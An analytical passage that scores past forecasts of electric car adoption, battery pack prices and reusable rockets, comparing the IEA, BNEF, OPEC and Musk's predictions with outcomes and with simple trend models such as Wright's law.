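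Kanehide Yahata, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, is one of the sceptics who deserves credit. He expected electric cars and plug-in hybrids to have no more than 1.5% of the market in 2015, and the growth rates in the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2020* (2020) imply that he was right. He declined to give a figure for 2020 because it depended on battery costs, which he didn't think he could predict.

Melton and colleagues list President Obama's goal of one million electric vehicles in the US by 2015 among several targets that the country missed. Americans bought 1.4 million in 2023 alone, according to the Environmental Defense Fund in *Electric vehicle sales are going further, faster than experts predicted* (2024).

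### How the official outlooks changed

The table shows how the IEA revised its main scenario for the world market.

| Edition | Electric share in 2025 | Electric share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | 17% |
| 2022 | 15% | 21% |
| 2023 | About 23% | 35% |
| 2025 | About 25% | About 40% |
| Outcome | 25% | Not yet known |

The 2021 row comes from the IEA's *Prospects for electric vehicle deployment* and includes vans. Sustainability by Numbers compiled the next two and estimated the 23% because the IEA said only "over 20%". The last forecasts come from newmobility.news' *IEA: one in four new cars will be electric in 2025* (2025) and the IEA's *Outlook for electric mobility*.

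The IEA's 2025 edition was accurate, but it came out after the year had begun. A fair comparison should use forecasts made the same number of years ahead. Four years ahead, the IEA expected sales of 13 million in 2025, which was about 35% too low. BloombergNEF (BNEF), an energy research firm, expected 14 million in its outlook four years ahead, according to Engineering News' *Internal combustion engine car sales in permanent decline*, and was about 30% too low. BNEF's forecast six years ahead, reported in Engineering News' *BloombergNEF expects 57% of car sales in 2040 to be electric* (2019), was 10 million, half the actual number.

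The IEA's error looks worse when measured by market share, because the 10% it forecast is 60% below the actual 25%. Its figures imply that it expected total sales of about 130 million cars and vans, whereas the 2025 results imply about 80 million cars. Part of the error in the share therefore came from overestimating total vehicle sales.

Even forecasts for the next few months could be badly wrong. In May 2020 BNEF published three pandemic scenarios, which Albanese (2020) presented in *Electric Vehicle Outlook 2020*. They put that year's sales between 1.5 million and 2.2 million, but actual sales were 3 million. The most optimistic scenario for 2023 was 6.1 million, less than half of actual sales. Scenarios should show how uncertain a forecast is, but BNEF assumed in all three that the pandemic would hold electric cars back. The IEA made a similar mistake in its 2020 edition, expecting sales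 to stay near the previous year's 2.1 million.

BNEF's 2019 forecast of 10 million electric car sales in 2025 was less accurate than a simple trend, so it had negative skill against that baseline. Carmakers had sold about two million electric cars in 2018, and sales had grown by more than 30% a year since 2016. Growth of 30% a year would have produced about 12.5 million sales in 2025, which was also too low, but closer to actual sales.

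### OPEC and the US government

OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, has the worst record of the major forecasters, and it has an interest in people believing that demand for oil will last. Zero Carbon Analytics' *OPEC’s flawed forecasts underestimate 8 years of EV growth* (2023) compares forecasts of the number of electric cars on the road.

| Forecaster | Average error of the 2018 forecast over the next four years | Early forecast of the 2022 fleet | 2021 forecast of the 2022 fleet |
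|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | −40% | About −90% (made in 2015) | −49% |
| IEA | +14% | −67% (made in 2016) | −9% |
| BNEF | −11% | Not given | Not given |

Forecasting the number of cars on the road is easier than forecasting sales, because most of next year's cars are already on the road. Yet OPEC's 2021 forecast for 2022 was 49% too low, which implies that it expected about 13 or 14 million electric cars, fewer than the roughly 16 million already on the road at the end of 2021. The comparison may slightly favor the IEA, since Zero Carbon Analytics used the IEA's own count of the actual fleet.

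OPEC's long-range forecasts changed even more. In 2015 it expected 4.7 million battery cars and 41 million plug-in hybrids on the world's roads in 2040. McKerracher (2025), who leads BNEF's transport research, notes in *Wayward EV Sales Forecasts* that the number of battery cars reached 4.7 million at the beginning of 2020. By 2017 OPEC had raised its total for 2040 to 235 million (CFO, 2017), and it later raised it to about 304 million (Gulf News, *Opec’s latest long-term forecasts seem to be missing much*). Readers in 2015 would have been right to ignore the forecast if they had known how much OPEC would revise it within two years.

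The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, made one surprisingly accurate forecast. In 2017 it expected electric vehicles to have about 8% of the US market in 2025, as The Hill's *Electric car sales predictions are all over the map* reported. The actual share was about 10%. The eight-year forecast was therefore about one fifth too low, a smaller error than the IEA and BNEF made in their four-year forecasts for the world market.

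That accuracy was partly luck, because US sales first exceeded most forecasts and then stalled. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for electric vehicles, collected 35 US forecasts, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. Sales in 2023 were higher than more than 85% of them had predicted. But only 13 organisations made the 35 forecasts, so many of the errors were not independent.

The EIA has since been more cautious, projecting in *Incentives and lower costs drive electric vehicle adoption* (2023) that electric vehicles would have 13% to 29% of the US market in 2050. The bottom of that range is only slightly above the 2025 share.

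### Forecasts that were too high

McKerracher shows that optimists about electric cars made mistakes as large as OPEC's, so OPEC's poor record is not a reason to assume that the boldest forecaster is usually right. In 2015 the investment firm ARK Invest forecast sales of 17 million battery cars in 2022, but carmakers sold fewer than eight million. CleanTechnica, a clean energy publication, gave 34 million as a conservative figure for 2025. The author Tony Seba predicted that every new vehicle sold in 2025 would be electric, four times the actual share. The IEA's 2021 forecast, by comparison, was 2.5 times too low.

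Many of the high forecasts date from the pandemic, when electric car sales were growing extremely fast, roughly doubling in 2021. If sales had kept doubling, they would have passed 100 million in 2025, when the world bought only about 80 million cars of any kind. Instead, sales have grown by about 3.5 million a year since 2021. Percentage growth has therefore fallen every year, and the trend that would have given good forecasts in 2019 no longer did by 2022.

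McKerracher advises readers to discard the most extreme forecasts because they are usually self-serving. This advice also suits BNEF, which sells forecasts that fall between the extremes. But he admits that the firm has had to raise its outlook and then lower it, and BNEF publishes a comparison with its earlier editions every year. ARK and CleanTechnica would be easier to trust if they did the same.

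### How much did subsidies and rules matter?

The IEA could object that its main scenario was never meant as a forecast. The scenario assumes governments will carry out policies they have already adopted or announced, and is intended to "hold up a mirror to the plans of policy makers". If governments do more, the actual figure can exceed the scenario's without any mistake in the IEA's model.

Policy changes explain part of the error. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the US passed the Inflation Reduction Act and the European Union tightened its emissions rules for cars. The IEA raised its forecast of electric cars' share of global sales in 2030 from 21% to 35%, although stronger sales also contributed. After the US government turned against electric cars, the IEA cut its forecast of their share of US sales in 2030 from 40% to 20%.

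The IEA underestimated the cars themselves as well as government policy. In 2021 it also published a more ambitious scenario, in which countries met all their targets and the world stayed on course for its climate goals. In that scenario, electric vehicles made up 35% of world sales in 2030. By 2025, the IEA expected existing policies alone to bring the 2030 share to about 40%.

The best evidence on subsidies comes from places that removed them suddenly. US tax credits expired at the end of September 2025. Battery cars had 12% of the US market that month and less than 6% in each remaining month of the year, according to the EIA (2026). Sales of all electric cars in the fourth quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier. Some buyers had rushed to beat the deadline, so the lasting effect is probably smaller. In Canada, the electric share fell from nearly 17% to 11% in the year after a national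 rebate ended. New Zealand's electric car sales dropped by 70% in 2024, after the country scrapped a discount.

China looks different. In 2025 it paid drivers 20,000 yuan to replace an old car with an electric one and 15,000 yuan to replace it with a new petrol one, so the extra incentive to go electric was only 5,000 yuan, or about $690. When several cities suspended the scheme in July, electric sales fell by 10% from June. BNEF had expected Chinese demand to depend on policy until 2025, but McKerracher says that ordinary consumer demand took over around 2022. Earlier subsidies had helped to build the industry, though, so China might not have reached 55% without them.

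Forecasters could have predicted some of the policies. The European Union tightens its emissions limits in five-year steps that it announces in advance. Sales there jumped in 2020 and 2021, grew slowly until 2024, and then rose by more than 30% in 2025. McKerracher says people who didn't know about the cycle mistook the first jump for a lasting trend.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted in 2021 the latest boost to electric car sales. A war in the Middle East disrupted fuel prices in 2026, and electric car sales reached records in 50 countries in the second quarter, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). The IEA now expects electric cars to have 29% of the world market and more than 60% of China's in 2026, but the number sold in China will probably stay flat because people there are buying fewer cars overall.

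The evidence suggests that the shift to electric cars was foreseeable, but that its speed depended heavily on governments. Musk's 2006 plan gave no dates, so it deserves credit only for predicting the shift.

### Tesla's numbers and prices

Musk's forecasts about Tesla itself are specific enough to score. Hudson Labs supplies all the figures in the table except those for the $35,000 car.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
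|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | The Model 3 will start at $35,000 | Tesla sold it at that price from February 2019 | Met late and briefly |
| January 2020 | More than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 | 499,550 | Very narrow miss |
| September 2020 | A $25,000 self-driving car in about three years | The cheapest Tesla cost about $36,990 in 2025 | Miss |
| September 2020 | 20 million cars a year before 2030 | 1.64 million in 2025 | Open |
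| January 2021 | Deliveries will grow by more than 50% in 2021 | 87% | Hit |
| April 2021 | The Model Y will probably be the world's best-selling vehicle in 2022 | It was in 2023 | Miss by a year |
| January 2022 | Deliveries will grow by more than 50% in 2022 | 40% | Miss |

The Model Y forecast is the most impressive, even though it counts as a miss. In the year before Musk made it, all electric cars together had less than 5% of the world market. The Model Y later outsold every petrol car in the world, though the forecast had a slip factor of about 1.6.

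The price forecasts are less impressive. Tesla began delivering the Model 3 in 2017, but sold only more expensive versions at first. It removed the $35,000 version from its website within weeks of launching it. US prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so after inflation the $36,990 car was cheaper than the one Musk had promised. The forecast of a $25,000 car still fails after adjusting for inflation, because that car would have cost about $31,000 in 2025 money.

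Growth of 50% a year was realistic for a while. If Tesla had kept it up from 2020, it would have delivered about 3.8 million cars in 2025, more than twice the actual number. Its deliveries grew by an average of 27% a year instead, with most of the growth coming by 2022. From 2022 to 2025, they rose by only about 25% in total.

The forecast of 20 million cars a year is still open but will almost certainly fail. To reach 20 million in 2029, Tesla would have to increase its sales by about 87% a year for four years, matching its 2021 growth each time. It would then be selling as many cars as all the world's electric carmakers together sold in 2025. Instead, its sales have been roughly flat. Tesla (2026) reported 486,532 deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, down 2% from a year earlier, according to *Tesla Q3 Deliveries Rise Q-o-Q* (2026).

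BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) reported that this result still beat Wall Street's estimates because demand recovered in Europe. The comparison with 2025 is also a little harsh, since American buyers were rushing to use the tax credits that autumn. Even so, four such quarters would total fewer than two million cars, a tenth of what Musk forecast.

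### Founders who made the same bet

Several other founders bet on electric cars at about the same time as Musk and lost. Shai Agassi started Better Place in 2007 to build stations that would swap a car's empty battery for a full one in minutes. The company raised about $850 million, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Coda, a Californian company, sold only about 100 of its battery cars before filing for bankruptcy the same year. Fisker Automotive, which made an expensive plug-in hybrid, also filed for bankruptcy that year.

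All three companies were right that cars would go electric, but they needed customers long before most people were ready to buy. The IEA estimates that only about 17,000 electric cars were on the world's roads in 2010. Better Place also bet that drivers would prefer swapping batteries to charging them, and a scorer should judge that narrower forecast separately.

Henrik Fisker founded a second electric car company, Fisker Inc., in 2016. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, when about a fifth of new cars worldwide were electric, so a small market can't explain its failure. Both of his companies failed even though he had been right about the technology for well over a decade.

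Tesla's survival is weak evidence that Musk understood the future of cars better than his rivals did. Agassi and Fisker, whose companies failed, could also have done well if judged only on whether they predicted the industry's direction. These well-known failures can't show how often such companies survive.

Chinese companies benefited most. They supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025, while European and North American carmakers supplied about 15% each, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). The IEA had not expected China to pull so far ahead. In its main scenario from 2021, electric cars and vans made up 35% of the Chinese market in 2030, slightly less than in Europe. By 2025, electric cars made up almost 55% of car sales in China and 28% in Europe.

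Chinese companies have also made electric cars affordable in countries that few early forecasts considered. Nepal had one of the world's largest increases in electric market share between 2020 and 2025, largely because of imports from China. In the first half of 2026, China exported almost as many electric cars as in all of 2025. Musk was right in 2006 that cheaper models would follow the expensive ones, but other companies now make most of the cheaper models.

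## Battery costs

For most of the 2010s, anyone who assumed that battery costs would keep falling at their past rate would have predicted them quite well, and better than most experts, although the analyst Kanehide Yahata thought them too uncertain to predict. A founder who predicted cheap batteries therefore needs to be compared with that trend as well as with expert opinion.

### What a price per kilowatt-hour measures

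Analysts usually state battery prices in dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity. A pack consists of cells plus the casing, cooling and electronics around them. In 2026 the cells for electric cars averaged $78 per kWh and the packs $104, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Checking a forecast of pack prices against cell prices would therefore make the actual price look 25% lower than it was.

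These figures come from BNEF's annual survey, the most widely quoted source. The average pack price in the newest edition, published on December 1, 2026, was $117 per kWh, up 5% and only the second annual increase since 2010. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Kothari attributes the rise mainly to demand for batteries that store power for electricity grids and data centres, and to US tariffs. The average is higher than the price of electric car packs because it also covers buses and commercial vehicles, whose packs cost $207 per kWh outside China.

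The next table shows the average pack price as BNEF published it and in 2026 dollars. The conversions are approximate.

| Year | As published | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,474 (restated in 2025) | $1,500 |
| 2019 | $156 | $202 |
| 2020 | $137 | $175 |
| 2021 | $132 | $161 |
| 2022 | $151 | $171 |
| 2023 | $139 | $151 |
| 2024 | $115 | $121 |
| 2025 | $108 | $111 |
| 2026 | $117 | $117 |

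BNEF restates its old prices for inflation in each new edition, so comparing prices from different editions can mislead. The published price fell 17%, from $139 in 2023 to $115 in 2024, but Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports BNEF's figure for the fall as 20%, because the firm had restated the 2023 price in 2024 dollars. Reports in 2020 put the 2010 price at $1,100, but McKerracher shows that by 2025 it had been restated as $1,474.

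A careless comparison can easily make a wrong forecast look right. Suppose someone forecast in 2014 that batteries would cost less than $100 per kWh in 2025.

| What the scorer checks | Price in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average pack | $108 | Miss |
| Average pack, in 2014 dollars | About $80 | Hit |
| Average pack in China | $84 | Hit |
| Electric car pack, in 2025 dollars | About $99 | Hit |
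| Electric car pack, in 2026 dollars | About $102 | Miss |
| Pack for stationary storage | About $70 | Hit |

The scorer should therefore settle the measure before looking up any prices and, if the forecaster didn't mention inflation, report both results.

Excess factory capacity and intense competition can also lower battery prices without making batteries cheaper to produce. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes part of that year's price drop to both.

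### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*x* ÷ *x*₀)⁻ᵇ

Here *C*₀ is the cost when the industry has made *x*₀ units in total, *C* is the cost when it has made *x*, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. The learning rate, the percentage fall with each doubling, is:

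learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

A learning rate of 20% means that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, so *b* is about 0.32. After seven doublings, cumulative production is 128 times its starting level and cost has fallen by 79%, to 0.8⁷, or 21%, of its starting level. A pack that began at $1,000 per kWh would then cost $210 per kWh.

The main alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two give the same forecast if production grows steadily, but differ when growth speeds up or slows down. At a steady 60% growth a year, for example, a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by about 14% a year.

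In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, using only the data available at past dates to forecast what came next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

Wright's law forecasts cost only for a given amount of production. Fuel cells had a learning rate too, about 13% on Greene and Duleep's assumptions, but carmakers never made enough of them for the cost to fall far.

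The law does not prove that production causes the fall either. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) found that battery prices also fell by 40% with each doubling in cumulative patent filings. Production and patent filings both rose over time, so it is hard to separate the effects of production, patents and time.

### Which trend line?

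Anyone could have drawn a trend line for battery prices, but the lines would have varied widely. Ziegler and Trancik collected 25 series of cell prices and found that earlier researchers had calculated learning rates from 14% to 30%. When they extrapolated the price data behind those studies, the projected date for cells to reach $75 per kWh ranged from 2009 to 2027.

They combined the most reliable series and estimated that cell prices had fallen by about 97% since 1991, after inflation. Between 1992 and 2016, prices fell by 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. If a battery's value also depends on how much energy it stores in a given space, which matters in a phone or a car, the learning rates rise to 27% and 31%.

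The choice of years matters even within one dataset. Ziegler and Trancik calculated the learning rate for every period of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016, and the results varied widely. A founder's admirers could therefore make his forecast look bold by picking a period with a low rate, and critics could do the reverse to make it look obvious.

Very different learning rates can each fit battery cost data closely, so a close fit doesn't show which rate is right. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric trucks, reports a 28% learning rate for battery packs that explains 99% of the variation in price. Nykvist and Nilsson (2015), in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*, reported an equally close fit for a rate of only 9%. They fitted their line to costs they had first smoothed with a model, because the raw estimates were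 too scattered to use.

Forecasting a range is the best answer to this problem. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Wright's law that calculates the likely error from how much a technology's costs have fluctuated in the past. Earlier tests of the method made roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. When Way and colleagues applied it to batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% range.

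This is strong evidence, but in the battery test, Way and colleagues used the amount of production that actually followed as an input. Someone forecasting in 2010 would not have known that amount and would have had to predict the growth of electric cars as well.

The years since 2019 have been a harder test for simple trends. The table projects prices forward from the 2019 pack price at three yearly rates of decline. Way and colleagues give roughly 10% as the long-run rate for batteries, solar and wind power. Ziegler and Trancik give 13% for battery cells. The Mack Institute, a research centre, found 16% when it repeated Nykvist and Nilsson's method for 2007 to 2019, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. All prices are in 2026 dollars.

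| Yearly fall | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $107 | $97 |
| 13% | $88 | $76 |
| 16% | $71 | $60 |
| Actual price | $111 | $117 |

The slowest trend was almost exactly right for 2025, but all three gave prices that were too low for 2026. The steepest was off by a factor of two for 2026, slightly worse than a forecast that prices would stay at their 2019 level. Wright's law would also have been too optimistic. With a 20% learning rate and production growing by 60% a year, the long-run rate in the truck study, it would have given a price of about $82 in 2025.

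One year of higher prices doesn't show that the long-term decline has ended. BNEF's Evelina Stoikou told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the short term but typically don't change their path over five or ten years. BNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

### Experts against simple models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts do better than these formulas. They took experts' survey estimates of the future costs of six energy technologies, used four simple models to generate forecasts from the same past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

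The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the study, notes that both the experts and the models were too pessimistic about five of the six. It also warns against generalising from so few technologies, especially as their costs are linked.

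The experts did worse, which is a little surprising because they may know about things that past data can't show, such as a promising new material. They did worse partly because they were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow.

Battery forecasts are similarly pessimistic, with exceptions. *Battery technology for electric and hybrid vehicles* (2010) asked experts what would happen if the US government spent $150 million a year on research. *Scientists predict downward trend in lithium-ion battery costs* describes a review of published forecasts led by Lukas Mauler of the University of Münster. The Verge Today reported what experts expected in September 2020, and EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) gives BloombergNEF's forecast. Nykvist and Nilsson quote the consulting firm McKinsey.

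| Made | Who | Forecast per kWh | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Panel of experts | 66% chance of less than $200, 20% chance of $90 or less | Packs have passed both levels, after inflation |
| 2012 | McKinsey | $200 in 2020 and $160 in 2025 | About $160 in 2019 |
| 2015 | Nykvist and Nilsson | About $230 in 2017–18 | Roughly $190 to $230 |
| 2020 | Experts in the press | $100 by 2023 | $139 |
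| 2021 | Mauler's review | $70 by 2050 | Storage packs reached about $70 in 2025 |
| Before 2025 | Experts on electric trucks | About $100 in 2050 | $115 in 2024 |
| December 2025 | BNEF | $105 in 2026 | $117 |

McKinsey was among the optimists in 2012, but battery prices still fell to its 2025 forecast about six years early, a slip factor of roughly 0.5. The truck experts did much worse, expecting prices to take until 2050 to reach a level that the market had almost reached in 2024. The IEA's predictions were similar.

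Nykvist and Nilsson found that such errors arise from outdated cost data. They collected 85 estimates of pack costs from journals, consultants, news reports and companies, and kept the 53 independent ones. Some papers published in 2012 still used costs from 2007 or 2008. The industry's average cost had fallen by 14% a year, from more than $1,000 in 2007 to about $410 in 2014, and the leading electric carmakers were paying about $300. Costs in 2014 were probably already below the average forecast for 2020.

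Their own forecast of $230 was good. The Mack Institute's average for 2019 was $161, which implies about $228 for 2017 and $192 for 2018 if costs fell 16% a year. But their data were very uncertain. The 95% interval for the leading companies' cost in 2014 ran from $140 to $620, so even a perfect method could have started from the wrong cost.

The two most recent optimistic forecasts failed. The experts who expected $100 by 2023 didn't foresee the jump in raw material prices in 2022. BNEF runs the survey and was forecasting only a year ahead, but its forecast for 2026 got the direction of the price change wrong, so repeating the 2025 price would have been more accurate.

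Large groups have done well over short periods. On Good Judgment Open, 191 people forecast the Mack Institute's battery cost figure for 2019. By the end of that year, they gave a 62% chance to the range from $155 to $170, and the actual figure was $160.96. Their Brier score for the correct range was 0.14, but this shows only that they could estimate the current price, which was itself hard to find.

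### Did Tesla's founders beat the trend?

In February 2012 Musk told analysts that the cost of cells would fall below $200 per kWh "in the not-too-distant future". Autoblog's *Battery cost dropping below $200 per kWh soon, says Tesla's Elon Musk* (2012) guessed that he meant 2015, but he gave no date, so his statement can't count as a correct forecast. It wasn't very contrarian either. The same article quotes the president of GS Yuasa, a battery maker, saying that its prices would soon be a quarter of their 2009 level.

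The forecasts became more specific when Tesla planned its first "gigafactory", a battery plant in Nevada built with Panasonic. The two companies expected it to cut costs by more than 30% between 2013 and 2017. In 2013 JB Straubel, a Tesla co-founder and its chief technology officer, indicated that the battery made up less than a quarter of the cost of most Model S cars. Nykvist and Nilsson convert this to about $310 per kWh, which a 30% cut would have reduced to about $217.

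Tesla probably achieved this. Before the factory had reached full capacity, the engineering society ASME wrote that most industry observers believed costs were already below $200. But Tesla doesn't publish its battery costs, so a strict scorer would mark the claim as unresolved.

More importantly, the forecast did not predict a faster fall in costs than the existing trend. Nykvist and Nilsson calculate that it implied a fall of about 7% a year, while costs had been falling by 8% a year for the leading carmakers and by 14% for the industry on average.

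In the summer of 2014, Musk said he would be disappointed if it took Tesla ten years to reach $100 per kWh for a battery pack. Extending Nykvist and Nilsson's two trends from 2014 gives 2024 prices of $130 per kWh for the leading companies and $91 for the industry, on either side of Musk's figure. The average pack cost $115 per kWh in 2024, or about $87 in 2014 dollars. Musk was right if he meant 2014 dollars and roughly right if he didn't, but extending the trends would also have given a roughly correct forecast.

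In 2015, Musk predicted a 500-mile electric car by 2025. Green Car Reports responded that if cells cost $200 per kWh and the cost fell by 7% a year, they would cost $96 per kWh by 2025, and a car could have twice the range for the same money. The site called this "simply a mathematical projection".

Musk also reasoned from the cost of materials. According to Elkind, Musk told a panel that the raw materials in a battery cost about $60 to $70 per kWh and that the gigafactory could bring the price close to that. Batteries then cost about $400 per kWh. This method is useful because it shows how far costs could fall, even when there is no past data. But the cost of materials is a poor guide to the lowest possible price, because manufacturers can switch materials. By 2026, cells made with lithium iron phosphate, which needs no nickel or cobalt, averaged $58 per kWh.

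Straubel's best-known forecast, reported in *Tesla's CTO envisions a future in which low cost batteries change everything* (Fehrenbacher, 2015), was that cheap batteries would transform transport and electricity over the next decade. He made it in July 2015 and described a future in which batteries powered every vehicle except planes and rockets. Ten years later, a quarter of new cars were electric and grid storage was growing fast, so he was broadly right about the direction, although "transform" is too vague to score.

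On this evidence, Musk and Straubel's forecasts were more accurate than those of most experts but little or no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Their achievement was to believe the trend and build a factory that would be profitable only if it continued. Many people could have made the same extrapolation in 2014 without being willing to risk billions of dollars on it.

Tesla also helped the trend continue. ASME put the gigafactory's planned output at about double the world's production at the time. Under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, a factory that doubles the number of batteries ever made lowers the cost by 20%. Tesla can therefore take credit for part of the fall in prices, but going from about $1,500 to $117 took many doublings, and other companies were responsible for most of them.

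### Battery Day

Musk's forecasts at Tesla's Battery Day in September 2020 went well beyond the trend. He said that a new cell, new materials and a new way of building the battery into the car would together cut the cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh) by 56%. He expected full production in about three years, according to Electricity Forum's *Elon Musk says cheaper, more powerful electric vehicle batteries*. Tesla also aimed to make 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of its own cells in 2022 and 3,000 GWh a year by 2030.

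| Statement | Deadline | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cost per kWh will fall by 56% | About September 2023 | Forecast and sales pitch | Unresolved |
| Tesla will make 100 GWh of its own cells | End of 2022 | Target | Missed |
| Tesla will make 3,000 GWh of cells a year | 2030 | Target | Open |

At a 20% learning rate, a 56% cut requires almost four doublings of production. If production grew by 60% a year, it would double only twice in three years, enough for a cut of about 36%. Musk was therefore forecasting that Tesla would improve much faster than the industry.

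Nobody outside Tesla can check whether it cut its battery costs by the 56% it forecast, because the company published neither its starting cost nor its later one. Two facts suggest that it may not have. A 56% cut from the average pack price in 2019 would have given $69 per kWh, and electric car packs still averaged $104 in 2026. Tesla also didn't launch the $25,000 car that the cheaper batteries were supposed to make possible. But a company can cut its costs and keep the savings as profit, so neither fact proves that the forecast failed.

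The 2022 target is much easier to score. In late December 2022, Tesla announced that it had made enough of the new cells in one week for more than 1,000 cars. At about 80 kWh per car, that is roughly 4 GWh a year, or 4% of the target.

To reach 3,000 GWh in 2030, Tesla would have to raise that rate about 750-fold in eight years, doubling it every ten months. An output of 3,000 GWh would be enough for more than 37 million cars a year, over 20 times Tesla's deliveries in 2025. Even if much of the output went into grid storage, Tesla would almost certainly miss the target.

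Musk said at the event that the new cell held five times as much energy as the old one. This was one of the event's most impressive numbers, but the comparison was careless because the new cell also has about 5.5 times the volume (it is 46 millimetres wide and 80 tall, compared with 21 and 70). The extra energy came from making the cell bigger, and on these figures each litre of battery held slightly less energy than before.

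## Reusable rockets

Unlike forecasters of battery costs, forecasters of reusable rockets had no falling cost trend to extend. Their main precedent was the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew repeatedly but never made cheap.

The forecast "reusable rockets will work" combines five claims, and some can be true of a rocket while others are false. In the table, the booster is the large first stage, and the upper stage carries the cargo the rest of the way to orbit.

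| Claim | Space Shuttle | Falcon 9 | Starship |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can land | Yes | Booster, since December 2015 | Both stages, but on different flights |
| It can fly again | Yes | Booster, since March 2017 | Booster only |
| Reuse saves the operator money | No | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Customers' prices fall sharply | No | No | Unknown |
| The whole vehicle is reusable | No | No, SpaceX dropped the plan | Not yet |

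### What NASA forecast for the Shuttle

The Shuttle's orbiter landed on a runway and ships recovered its two solid-fuel boosters from the sea, so NASA had to replace only the large fuel tank after each flight. In a January 1972 economic analysis for NASA, the consulting firm Mathematica assumed the Shuttle would fly 514 times from 1979 to 1990. NASA estimated that each flight would cost about $10.5 million in 1971 dollars.

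| | Forecast in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from 1979 to 1990 | 514 | 38 |
| Flights per year | About 43 | 4.5 on average from 1981 to 2011, and never more than 9 |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $57 million | About $1.2 billion |

The policy researchers Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly calculated the $1.2 billion figure in 2011. It covers only the years when the Shuttle was flying, and including development costs raises it to about $1.5 billion. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of at least 21.

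Mathematica calculated that the Shuttle would pay for itself at about 25 to 30 flights a year, a rate it never approached in its 135 flights. But low demand can't explain the whole error in the forecast cost per flight. NASA was spending about $5.4 billion a year for 4.5 flights. Even if the Shuttle had flown 43 times a year for the same money, each flight would have cost about $126 million, more than twice the forecast.

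Later sceptics had good reason for doubt, because the Shuttle had shown that reusing a spacecraft was possible but didn't guarantee savings.

### Private companies that ran out of money

Several private companies tried to build better reusable rockets in the 1990s. Kistler Aerospace planned a rocket whose two stages would both come down by parachute and land on airbags. It filed for bankruptcy in 2003 with roughly $600 million of debt and no launches. In 2006 its successor, Rocketplane Kistler, won support from the same NASA programme that helped pay for Falcon 9, but NASA ended the agreement a year later because the company hadn't raised enough private money.

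Rotary Rocket, which Gary Hudson co-founded in 1996, designed a single-stage craft to carry a crew to orbit and come down under spinning blades, like a helicopter. A test version made three short hops in 1999, and the company closed in 2001.

Both companies had expected to launch large fleets of communications satellites. That market collapsed at the end of the decade, when the satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt and others cancelled their plans. Neither company got far enough to show whether its rocket would have worked, so their failures are better evidence about funding and demand than about engineering. Still, an investor considering SpaceX in 2002 would have known of no private company that had put a reusable rocket into orbit.

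### Musk's dates for Falcon 9

The table lists some of Musk's public statements about reusing Falcon 9.

| Made | Statement | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Both stages will return and fly again | The booster did, but SpaceX gave up on the upper stage in 2018 | No date given |
| October 2014 | An 80% to 90% chance that a booster will land within 12 months, fit to fly again | Landed after 14 months | 1.2 |
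| April 2016 | A booster that has just landed could fly again by June | It flew in March 2017 | 4.3 |
| May 2018 | One booster will launch twice within 24 hours by the end of 2019 | The shortest gap was still about nine days in March 2025 | Missed |
| May 2018 | The newest version will fly ten times without major refurbishment | One booster reached ten flights in May 2021 | No date given |

The 2014 forecast is unusually useful because it includes a probability. If we take the middle of Musk's range, 85%, his Brier score is 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%. Yet he missed by only two months, on something no company had done with an orbital rocket. Musk may not have thought very hard about such numbers. In January 2015 he replied "I pretty much made that up" when a Reddit user asked about the 50% chance he had given SpaceX of landing on a floating platform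 at the first attempt.

A launch pad explosion in September 2016 grounded Falcon 9 for more than four months and delayed the first reflight. The explosion doesn't explain why the reflight missed its June date, which had already passed.

Outsiders were making the same kind of mistake by this time. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected SpaceX to land a booster on a barge by March 2016, according to Futurism's *This Site Keeps Track of Elon Musk’s Predictions About The Future*. SpaceX did it on April 8. By early 2016, interested amateurs expected a booster landing, which had been a contrarian forecast in 2011.

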